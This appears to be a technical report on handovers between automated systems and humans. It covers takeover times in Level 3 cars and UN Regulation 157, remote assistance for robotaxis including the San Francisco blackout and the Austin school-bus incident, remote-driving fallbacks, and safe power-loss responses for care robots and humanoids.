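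Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot show which time budget is safe. Only five of the studies used a real car, and the means exclude people who never responded. Collisions also depend on the slowest drivers, not the average one. In the meta-analysis, conditions with a longer mean takeover time also tend to have a wider spread of times.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied non-urgent handovers, such as those before a motorway exit. They asked 26 people in a simulator to read a newspaper or monitor the system, and to take control when prompted. The readers were slower, and their times varied more. At a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h), takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Over to You, Automation*, 2017). Eriksson and Stanton argued that designers should plan for this whole range instead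 of the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

Two groups of drivers with the same average response time can differ greatly in how often they respond late. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second in the first and 3 seconds in the second, and that the times follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few responses are much slower than the rest. About 1 driver in 18,000 in the first group needs more than 10 seconds, compared with about 1 in 32 in the second. With 100,000 handovers a day, there would be about 5 responses later than 10 seconds if all the drivers were like the first group, and about 3,100 if they were like the second. Each late response may leave a car standing in a lane.

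Sleep makes takeovers much slower. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) tested 24 people in a simulator in the evening, after asking them to sleep no more than four hours the night before. Participants lay in a seat reclined to 45 degrees and were told to nap for up to an hour. When the takeover request came, the seat moved upright and they had 30 seconds to press a button. The mean takeover time was 16.4 seconds (standard deviation 6.4). This apparently includes drives in which people were already awake, so sleepiness, the reclined seat and the long time limit probably all contributed.

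People who woke from deeper sleep also made more driving errors. Their brain activity still showed signs of sleep, while their hearts beat about 10 times a minute faster than those of people who had been awake, perhaps from stress. Tomzig and colleagues mention aviation guidelines that recommend waiting 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed.

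At 130 km/h, these times correspond to the following distances:

| Measurement | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the means in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis | 2.72 s | 98 m |
| Ten seconds, the usual minimum under UN Regulation 157 | 10 s | 361 m |
| Attention to the road back to normal in Gothenburg | 15 s | 542 m |
| Mean for the sleep-deprived drivers | 16.4 s | 592 m |
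| Longest mean in the meta-analysis | 19.79 s | 715 m |
| Slowest takeover without urgency | 25.7 s | 928 m |

Test drivers and attentive volunteers take over much faster than distracted drivers. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes Level 2 tests in real cars with young, experienced and highly attentive drivers, and treats their times as relatively short reference values. A carmaker that based its takeover time limit on such drivers would leave too little time for someone absorbed in a film.

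Liang and colleagues propose a time budget that changes with the driver. The car would predict the takeover time and add a buffer for understanding the scene and manoeuvring. In the experiments they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. If the same buffer suited the sleep-deprived drivers, they would need 22.4 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 809 m. Drivers may need a larger buffer when they are slower, but they may also take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

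### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 applies on motorway-type roads and originally limited automated lane-keeping systems to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022) and entered into force on 4 January 2023 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No. 157*).

The ten seconds that the driver has to respond are a minimum for ordinary cases. The car may slow down in the meantime, so the distances below are for one that holds 130 km/h and then brakes at the regulation's limit of 4 m/s²:

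| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Issues the request and continues driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent, with a vibration or a similar signal | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins an automatic stop if nobody has taken over | 361 m |
| 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

When the request begins, the car must also switch off any film or game on its own displays, according to UNECE's introduction to the regulation. It cannot switch off the driver's phone, and holding a device is one of the things that most delay people in taking control.

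If the car or its driving system has a severe failure, the stop may begin immediately. A car that has lost most of its sensors might not be able to drive another 361 m safely, even if the driver would have responded after five seconds.

The timing of the request also depends on how predictable the problem is. A draft standard for the same kind of system, from the Automotive Research Association of India (ARAI), distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. For a planned event, the UN regulation requires the car to issue the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 m before the point where the car can no longer drive itself. For an unplanned event, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

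### Checking that the driver is available

The car must also check beforehand that somebody could respond. Regulation 157 requires the driver to be in the seat with the belt fastened. It requires at least two separate signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

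If a driver falls asleep right after showing the last sign of being awake, the car may take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15, wait for 10 and brake for 9. In those 64 seconds, a car that starts at 130 km/h covers about 2.1 km. The car is still driving itself during that time, so a sleeping driver is a danger mainly if the car needs the driver to take over before it has stopped.

The UN rules of June 2026 apply to a much wider range of driving systems. A system that relies on a person must verify that this fallback user is ready before it transfers control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. A list of amendments on GlobalAutoRegs shows that the provisions also mention gaze directed at the area relevant to the driving task.

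Checking a driver's gaze at the moment of transfer would catch inattention that a check for wakefulness misses. Many of the drivers in Gothenburg were awake and pressed the buttons when asked, but were looking mostly at the display. If the car had waited for them to look at the road, it would have handed over control later, but they would at least have seen the traffic first.

Japan's representative explained, in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, that the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety case (its documented argument that the vehicle is safe) than on tests with fixed pass marks. Manufacturers will therefore probably have some freedom in how they check a driver's readiness, but they will need evidence that their method works. Eye-tracking cameras are sensitive to lighting and obstructions, and sensors for mental workload are still at an early stage. *Driver state detection and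 recognition in conditional automated driving* also lists anger and frustration among the states that affect takeovers, and these are harder to detect than closed eyes.

### Planned exits and sudden hazards

Handover works best when the car can predict well in advance that it will reach the limit of what it can handle. A car with a map can request a handover 2 km before a motorway exit, which gives the driver 55 seconds at 130 km/h. Even the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have had almost half a minute left to look around. If the driver doesn't respond, the car still has time to choose a good place to stop.

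When a hazard is sudden, the car has no time to ask the driver to take over. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a stationary lorry 250 m ahead, less than 7 seconds away. If the car holds its speed and the driver starts braking at 7 m/s² after 6 seconds, only 33 m remain and the car hits the lorry at about 104 km/h. If the car itself brakes at the same rate immediately, it stops after 93 m. It should therefore brake without waiting for the driver, and it can alert the driver at the same time.

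Regulation 157 requires the system, not the driver, to manage all situations while it is active, including failures, according to the original text on Lexploria, a legal database. Defenders of Level 3 can fairly say that the rules already forbid leaving the driver to handle the two-second emergencies that critics point to.

The cases in between are harder. The car may have a minute's warning of heavy rain, but if it first detects missing lane markings 100 m ahead, it reaches that stretch in under three seconds. It then has to drive for at least another seven seconds on road it was not designed for, or slow down sharply. To be safe in these cases, the car has to handle conditions somewhat beyond its operational design domain, which reduces the cost advantage of relying on a driver.

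Since the car must be able to stop safely without a response, the driver helps mainly by making the stop unnecessary. In the earlier example of a car with failing sensors, standing in a lane for 20 minutes carried a risk of 1,000 serious crashes per million stops. Handing over to an alert driver is safer unless more than one takeover in 1,000 ends in a serious crash. If the driver has just woken up and the road has an empty hard shoulder, stopping first and handing over afterwards may well be the better default. At the example's rate of 2 per million for each minute on the shoulder, giving the driver five minutes there to wake up would carry a risk of 10 per million, plus the risk of pulling over and rejoining the traffic.

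### The retreat from Level 3

Few new cars in Europe and the United States still rely on this kind of handover. When heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW was giving it up, only BMW's 7 Series and Mercedes' S-Class and EQS offered it in Germany. BMW had charged €6,000 for its system, which worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. BMW planned to drop the system when it updated the 7 Series in late April 2026, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026).

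Mercedes's Drive Pilot system could drive at up to 95 km/h in Germany. In the United States, it was the only system for personal cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported in January 2026 that Mercedes had withdrawn it, at least temporarily. S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes to drop the system from both models during the year. Stellantis had already shelved its own system in 2025.

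BMW cited low demand and limited benefit to customers as reasons for its retreat from L3, and the retreat does not show that handovers caused crashes. But frequent handovers may have helped make the systems unattractive, since S&P Global mentions regular deactivation among the reasons they disappointed buyers. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW's handover problem was "managed rather than solved".

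These systems also ran well below the 130 km/h that Regulation 157 allows. In ten seconds, a car covers 167 m at 60 km/h and 264 m at 95 km/h, so experience with them provides little evidence about handovers at full motorway speed. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph). China's new mandatory standard also provides for Level 3.

For now, BMW and Mercedes are concentrating on advanced Level 2 systems. These still require handovers, since the supervising driver may have to step in at any moment, often without a request. In a statistical model by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took over in an average of 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 seconds at Level 3 and above, with other conditions equal. At 130 km/h, a car travels 19 m in that difference, but a Level 2 driver who has stopped paying attention may not notice the problem.

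## Asking a remote operator

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over. When its software is unsure, it can send a request to a person in an operations centre, who may be on another continent. That person can advise the car or drive it remotely.

In remote assistance, where the car keeps control, a remote agent might answer a yes-or-no question, approve the car's plan or suggest a path. Motional's letter to a US senator gives the example of a robotaxi stuck in a crowded pick-up area, where an agent suggests two lane changes in a row. The car makes them only if its own sensors show that it is safe.

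In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, typically with a wheel and pedals. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the car doesn't necessarily need an automated driving system.

Some companies have tools that are close to the line between the two. Tesla told the same senator in a letter that its staff may drive a robotaxi directly as a last resort. They can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

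### Where the time goes

Response latency is the whole time from a robot's request to its carrying out the human's answer. The time the robot takes to recognise that it needs help comes on top, so there are six delays to consider:

1. **Detection:** the software recognises that it cannot resolve the situation.
2. **Network delay:** the request and the camera images travel to the operations centre, and the answer later travels back.
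3. **Queue:** the request waits for a free agent.
4. **Understanding the scene:** the agent works out what is happening around the car.
5. **Answering:** the agent decides and enters an answer.
6. **Execution:** the car checks the answer against what its sensors now show, and acts on it.

Remote operators usually know nothing about the scene when a request arrives. Waymo's agents don't watch particular cars, and after each answer they return to a common pool, so the next request may come from another city. Sharing agents this way saves a lot of money. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), an expert stressed that remote operation is profitable only if operators do other work while they wait.

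A remote agent has to work out the traffic situation from video, whereas a driver has at least felt the car slow down. Even so, drivers' attention in the Gothenburg experiment took about 15 seconds to return to normal after a takeover request. A remote agent may still need less time, because many requests concern a single fact, such as whether a road is closed.

Drawing a path round an obstacle probably takes longer than clicking "yes", so the form of the answer also affects how long a robot waits. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people help automated vehicles past road works by planning a path, guiding the trajectory or setting waypoints. Up to four vehicles requested help at once. If one operator handled four requests in turn and took 20 seconds over each, the last vehicle would wait 80 seconds for its answer.

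### What seven companies told the Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance. All seven replied by letter, with Interiano writing for Aurora. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, presents the results, drawing on the letters and on follow-up messages from the companies.

| Company | One-way network delay | What the vehicle does without a link or an answer |
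|---|---|---|
| Aurora | not disclosed | makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | not disclosed |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | moves to a safe position or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | 200 ms | comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) | drives on until it can pull over |
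| Zoox | at worst 333 ms | can pull over by itself |

Only Waymo said how long a car waits for an answer. The average wait, including transmission and the agent's review, is "a matter of seconds". Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although not all the vehicles are on the road at once.

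Doubling Waymo's one-way medians gives round trips of about 300 and 500 milliseconds. The table compares these with two assumed times for an agent to look at the scene and answer:

| Delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| 300 ms round trip | 4.2 m |
| 500 ms round trip | 6.9 m |
| Agent takes 5 seconds | 69 m |
| Agent takes 20 seconds | 278 m |

Even with the quicker agent, the human's share of the delay is at least ten times the network's. Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its domestic one, which Senator Edward J. Markey's staff criticise. At 50 km/h, the car travels only 2.8 m further during the longer round trip, and it can still brake for itself in the meantime. The same difference would be much more serious in remote driving, because the driver reacts to old images and each correction arrives late. The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds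 can make remote driving dangerous. They know of no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is reasonable as a point about driving ability, but working out how many agents a fleet needs still requires the number. Motional disclosed only what its requests are about. Unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, but these percentages don't show whether the total has fallen.

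A slow answer can also be harder to handle than a lost connection. Waymo designed its cars to find a place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable link. But if the link works and the remote agents are busy, the car may keep waiting.

### The San Francisco backlog

This seems to have happened in the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that a car requesting confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits until an agent has dealt with the request.

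Signals began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests to remote operators rose far above the usual level, answers slowed down, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, nearly two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest.

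Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reported incidents peaked from 6 to 8 pm, after the suspension. Cars that were finishing a trip or returning to the depot presumably still had to cross dark junctions.

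Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also had a queue. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and an ambulance stuck behind a stopped Waymo arrived 40 minutes late.

At first, experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo later attributed the delays to the surge in requests. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* adds that the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests might have made the delays keep growing.

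Outsiders cannot easily check which explanation is right. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, points out that the company has not disclosed the number of requests, the response times or the number of cars that stalled at junctions. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo also declined at a March 2026 city hearing to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

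### How the queue grows

A surge of requests can quickly overwhelm the agents. If 1,000 cars share 70 agents and each answer takes an agent 20 seconds, the agents can together give 70 / 20 = 3.5 answers per second. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, but its agents also serve other cities, so each agent probably had more cars to serve than in this example.

On an ordinary day, each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, so the fleet makes about 0.8 requests per second and keeps about 16 agents busy. A car almost always reaches a free agent at once and gets its answer in about 20 seconds.

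During a blackout, each car might need an answer after every two minutes of driving. The fleet would then make about seven requests per second if answers still took 20 seconds, twice as many as the agents can handle. The queue therefore grows, but not forever, because a car that is waiting makes no new requests. If R is the time from request to answer, each car makes one request every 120 + R seconds. The queue settles when the fleet makes 3.5 requests per second:

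1,000 / (120 + R) = 3.5

R = 1,000 / 3.5 − 120 = 166 seconds

| Driving time between requests | Time to an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 s | 16 |
| 5 minutes | about 20 s | 63 |
| 4 minutes | 46 s | 160 |
| 3 minutes | 106 s | 370 |
| 2 minutes | 166 s | 580 |

Requests can become four times as frequent with hardly any effect on the answer time. After that, shortening the time between requests by a minute lengthens the wait by a minute. At one request every two minutes, more than half the fleet is stopped. In the units of the earlier cost example, asking costs 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5 on the ordinary day and 8.8 in the blackout, while acting at once costs 2.0. Asking is therefore the better default on the ordinary day but much worse than acting in the blackout, so the right default can change within a day.

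A company that staffed its centre for average demand would not be prepared for a power cut, which gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. An earthquake, a flood or a faulty software update could do the same. When cars get into difficulty independently, their requests spread out over time. With an average of 16 cars waiting, the number would exceed 30 less than 0.1% of the time, so 70 agents would seem ample.

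A real situation may also get worse over time. Stopped cars block other cars, which may then need help too, and agents may take longer to answer when the scene is chaotic. If each answer takes 30 seconds instead of 20, the wait in the example rises from 166 to 309 seconds.

To bring the answer time back to 20 seconds, the company would need about 143 agents, twice as many as it has. If the cars instead handled four out of five dark junctions without confirmation, each would make a request every 10 minutes, and about 32 agents would be enough.

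Waymo's main approach was to reduce requests by marking blackout areas, so that cars there need confirmation less often. An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. In a different kind of emergency, though, the cars will send different requests, so it would also be useful to set a deadline after which a car stops waiting for an answer.

Smith argues that waiting in a traffic lane also affects how regulators should classify the system. If a car pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, he says Level 3 is arguably a better description than Level 4. A human driver would also pause at a dark junction, but not for nearly three minutes.

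### A wrong answer in Austin

A quick answer can be wrong. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, which in Texas means drivers in both directions must stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

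Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

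The car's default, to stop and ask, was correct in this case. If nobody had answered, it would presumably have stayed there until the bus left. In the cost rule, h is the rate at which the human answers wrongly. It is easy to set h too low because people tend to treat the human's answer as correct.

Senator Edward J. Markey's staff ask whether the agent had a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. A missing licence seems an unlikely cause because Waymo's agents without US licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. Outdated images also seem an unlikely cause, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The other cars passing the bus may have misled the agent, or the agent may not have seen the signals clearly. As of its March account, the NTSB had not determined the cause.

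A month before the incident, during a federal inquiry into its cars passing school buses, Waymo told regulators about a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Better software may reduce how often a car is unsure about a bus, but it doesn't correct a remote agent's wrong answer.

### When a car should overrule advice

The companies all claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In Waymo's example, an agent suggested a path, and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car is well placed to make this decision because it has current sensor data, while the agent sees a slightly delayed image.

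In Austin, however, the car requested help because its software could not determine whether the bus's signals were active, so it could not reliably check the operator's answer. A collision check would have approved driving past the bus, because the car was not on course to hit anything it could detect. The law requires drivers to stop because a child might step out from behind the bus.

A car can still do better than simply accepting the answer, by combining it with its own estimate. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 60%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

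(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 7%

If passing a bus with active signals does 100 units of harm on average, driving on has an expected harm of about 7 units. Waiting 20 seconds for a second agent does 1.0 unit, so the car should get another opinion. If the second agent also answers "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to 0.4% and the car can go. If the software's initial estimate had been only 10%, a single "No" would have reduced it to 0.6%, and the car could have gone at once.

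This calculation assumes that the software's estimate is realistic and that the agents make mistakes independently. If both agents see the same blurred image, the second opinion helps much less. The second agent should therefore see a different camera view, or at least not see the first agent's answer.

A car can also overrule remote agents too readily. If it rejects every suggestion, it stays where it is no matter how many agents are free, which was one of Smith's possible explanations for the jams in San Francisco. A car can usually follow advice to stay still even if its software has judged it safe to move, because the agent may have noticed something the software missed. It should follow advice to move only if the move passes its own checks. The exception is a place where standing still is itself dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

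### When the link to a remote driver drops

A remote driver cannot do anything once the connection fails, so the car has to bring itself to a safe stop. Brettin and colleagues use road works to show why this is difficult. An automated car reaches road works outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, who starts guiding it through. Halfway along, the connection drops. The automated driving system is the obvious backup, but its designers did not build it for road works.

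The simplest alternative is to brake in a straight line. If a car at 50 km/h takes half a second to detect that the link is gone and then brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 31 m with nobody steering. In road works, it could hit a barrier or a group of workers. In earlier simulations, Brettin and some of the same colleagues varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted. They concluded that straight-line braking on an urban road could be unsafe because of the risk of a rear-end collision. According to British guidance, BSI Flex 1886, straight-line braking is also unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many situations.

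At 16 km/h, Tesla's limit for remote driving, the same car would stop within 5 m. A low speed limit therefore solves much of the problem when a car only has to clear a junction, but not when it has to travel several kilometres.

A company can make a car's connection more reliable by fitting several modems and avoiding areas with poor coverage, but the connection can still fail because the company doesn't control the mobile masts or how many other people are using them. Engineers have also proposed keeping a corridor ahead of the car free, so that it has room to brake if the connection fails. This works only where the car can keep enough distance from everything in front of it.

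Brettin and colleagues propose that a person may drive or advise a car remotely only in conditions where the car can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. The limit therefore depends on the car rather than the network. They suggest a separate on-board system for the manoeuvre. In their example, the automated driving system handles a motorway in dry weather, and a remote operator may take over in rain because the separate system can still stop the car safely. Neither the automated driving system nor the remote operator may operate the car in snow.

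Under this rule, a remotely driven car would need an automatic fallback even in places where its automated system cannot drive. This removes much of the appeal of remote driving, which companies often present as a way to reach those places. The researchers acknowledge that the fallback amounts to a Level 4 system, since no driver is available if something goes wrong. It could still be simpler than a full driving system, because reaching a safe stop is easier than completing the trip. The proposal is a concept that has not been built or tested, and one of its four authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven vehicles.

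The law partly follows the same approach. The British guidance calls for enough self-driving ability on board to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link fails. A German regulation of July 2025 permits remotely driven vehicles and also requires such a function, but does not specify in detail how it must work. ISO's standard for minimal risk manoeuvres conflicts with the proposal because it treats the manoeuvre as part of the automated driving system, not as the job of a separate system.

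### Which decisions can wait for an answer

A car can leave a decision to a remote operator if it can remain in a tolerable state until the answer arrives. The relevant wait is for an unusually slow answer, which may take several minutes, rather than the average of a few seconds.

| Situation | What the car can do in the meantime | Can it wait for a remote answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs into the road | nothing, with under 2 seconds left | no |
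| Cones close the lane 200 m ahead at 105 km/h | slow down, with 7 seconds left at full speed | no, unless it learned of the closure earlier |
| A traffic signal is dark | stand in the lane | for perhaps half a minute |
| A school bus may be loading | stand in the lane | yes, usually until the bus leaves |
| The car has pulled over with a fault | stay there | yes, for minutes |

Advance warning can give a robot time to ask a remote operator when it would otherwise have to decide alone. At 105 km/h, a car covers 583 m in 20 seconds, which is further than the distance at which it can reliably recognise a few cones marking a closure. If another car has reported the closure, or the road authority has put it on a map, the car can send its question 2 km before reaching it and have more than a minute to receive the answer.

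The case for waiting is clearest after a collision that may involve a person. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about a tenth of a second, but it told the senator in its letter that its cars pull over after a collision with or without confirmation. The car in Santa Monica, however, stayed where it was until an agent directed it to the side of the road. The brief wait that Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash is practical only if collision alerts go to the front of the queue.

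## Care robots: holding a person and deciding when to call for help

A robot lifting a patient out of bed can injure them by losing power or hesitating too long. A driverless car that has pulled over with a fault can wait minutes for a remote operator to answer, because its motors aren't holding anyone up. Care robots also have to respond to people they aren't touching, such as a man lying on the kitchen floor who doesn't answer, or a woman who refuses her tablets. The robot doesn't injure them by standing still, but their condition may get worse while it waits.

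### Freezing, holding, releasing and lowering

A robot that loses power or confidence while supporting someone can respond in four ways:

- **Freezing:** brakes lock the joints or wheels where they are.
- **Holding:** the motors stay on and keep adjusting to the person's movements.
- **Releasing:** the joints go limp or the grip opens.
- **Lowering slowly:** the robot brings the person down to a bed, a chair or the floor at a controlled speed.

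The likely injury depends on the machine:

| Response | Lifting robot | Powered walking aid | Exoskeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | the patient hangs in one position, with pressure on skin and chest | the wheels lock and the user pitches forward | a leg locks in mid-step and the wearer topples |
| Holding | the same, more slowly, until the battery runs out | little risk while the user stands still | the wearer tires or loses balance |
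| Releasing | the patient drops | the aid rolls away and the user falls | a weak knee buckles |
| Lowering slowly | a foot or hand gets trapped underneath | the user ends up on the floor | the wearer sits down where there is no chair |

Suppose a robot is holding a patient 60 cm above a bed when its motors lose power. If its arms go limp, the patient falls for 0.35 seconds and lands at 12 km/h. If the robot lowers the patient at 10 cm per second, the descent takes six seconds. Gravity pulls the patient down, so lowering needs a controllable brake but hardly any power, and a designer can make lowering the robot's response to a power cut. Many ordinary patient hoists have a manual lowering control for the same reason.

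Lowering a patient also requires a safe surface beneath them. If a carer has already moved the wheelchair away, the robot should hold the patient while somebody clears a space. With a backup battery of 50 watt-hours and a holding power of 200 watts, it could hold for up to 15 minutes, which makes holding a fail-operational function with a stated time limit. A robot that is only unsure can hold for a few seconds, ask the patient or carer, and then lower the patient. The designer can also reduce the danger beforehand by having the robot carry the patient 20 cm above the bed instead of 60 cm, which cuts the energy of a fall by two-thirds.

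The two simplest responses for a walking aid, locking the wheels and letting them roll freely, are both risky. Someone walking at 0.8 m/s and leaning on the handles will probably fall over them if the wheels lock. On a 5% slope, an aid with freely rolling wheels can run about a metre ahead of its user within two seconds. Braking gently at 0.5 m/s² stops the aid in 64 cm, which gives the user time to stop with it.

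Choosing a default for an exoskeleton is harder because the wearer can't let go of it. If the suit goes limp on a warehouse worker with healthy legs, that is usually fine because the suit only becomes heavy. Someone whose legs can't carry them would fall. The right default therefore depends on who is wearing the suit, and a manufacturer that sells one model to both groups would need two settings.

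### What ISO 13482 covers

The main international safety standard for care robots is ISO 13482. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers servant robots that move around and fetch things, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people. It distinguishes assistant robots fastened to the user, such as exoskeletons, from those the user can let go of, such as powered walking aids.

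The standard defines a safe state as one in which the robot does not present "an impending hazard", but it does not specify a time frame. A robot that freezes with a patient in its arms may present no impending hazard for the first minute but a serious one after half an hour.

The manufacturer must identify the hazards of each design, especially wrong autonomous decisions, unexpected movements by people, and users' differing physical conditions. It must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable for the application and intended use. ISO noted in 2014 that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury limits for collisions. Manufacturers therefore had to justify many of their own limits.

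The revision covers loss of power more fully. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the second edition, has a clause on power failure or shutdown for all robots and another for wearable ones. It also introduces the "low-power wearable robot", which the user can overpower. This category is useful for choosing a default because the wearer can correct the robot's mistakes. ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025.

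The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 drops the clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting them. Both the draft and the earlier edition also exclude medical devices. As a result, the standard may not cover a robot that lifts hospital patients from bed to wheelchair, which is the clearest case of a machine that must not simply switch off. Such a robot may have to meet rules for medical equipment instead.

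### Robots that fall over without power

A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright by constantly making small corrections, so an emergency stop that cuts its power makes it fall. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, notes in a report on humanoids that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable at rest. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

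ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill part of this gap. According to ISO's proposal, factories were already using balancing robots, but no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development. The committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces closed to the public, and excludes exoskeletons and robots that people ride. For other settings, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. A humanoid that helps residents in a care home would therefore fall outside the one standard written for balancing robots.

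Since some falls are unavoidable, researchers have tried to make them less violent. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, gave a Unitree G1 humanoid two extra pieces of software. A small neural network reads the robot's tilt and joint sensors 50 times a second and predicts whether a fall has become unavoidable. If so, a second controller takes over and tries to land with as little damage as possible. It learned to do this by trial and error in simulation. The researchers then compared it with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

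| Response during the fall | Average peak contact force | Contact with protected parts, such as head and hands |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold an upright pose | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Let the joints yield against resistance | 3,138 N | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

The robot typically pulled in its legs to lower its pelvis, then braced itself with its elbows. On the real machine, the peak impulse was 22% lower than when the joints merely yielded (286 newton-seconds versus 367). The gain is worthwhile but smaller than the simulated forces suggest. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it doesn't cover stairs.

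The ranking was similar for another system. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared active falling with what it calls freezing, in which the motors produce no torque and the robot collapses. Freezing, which this report calls releasing, caused the highest accelerations and joint forces.

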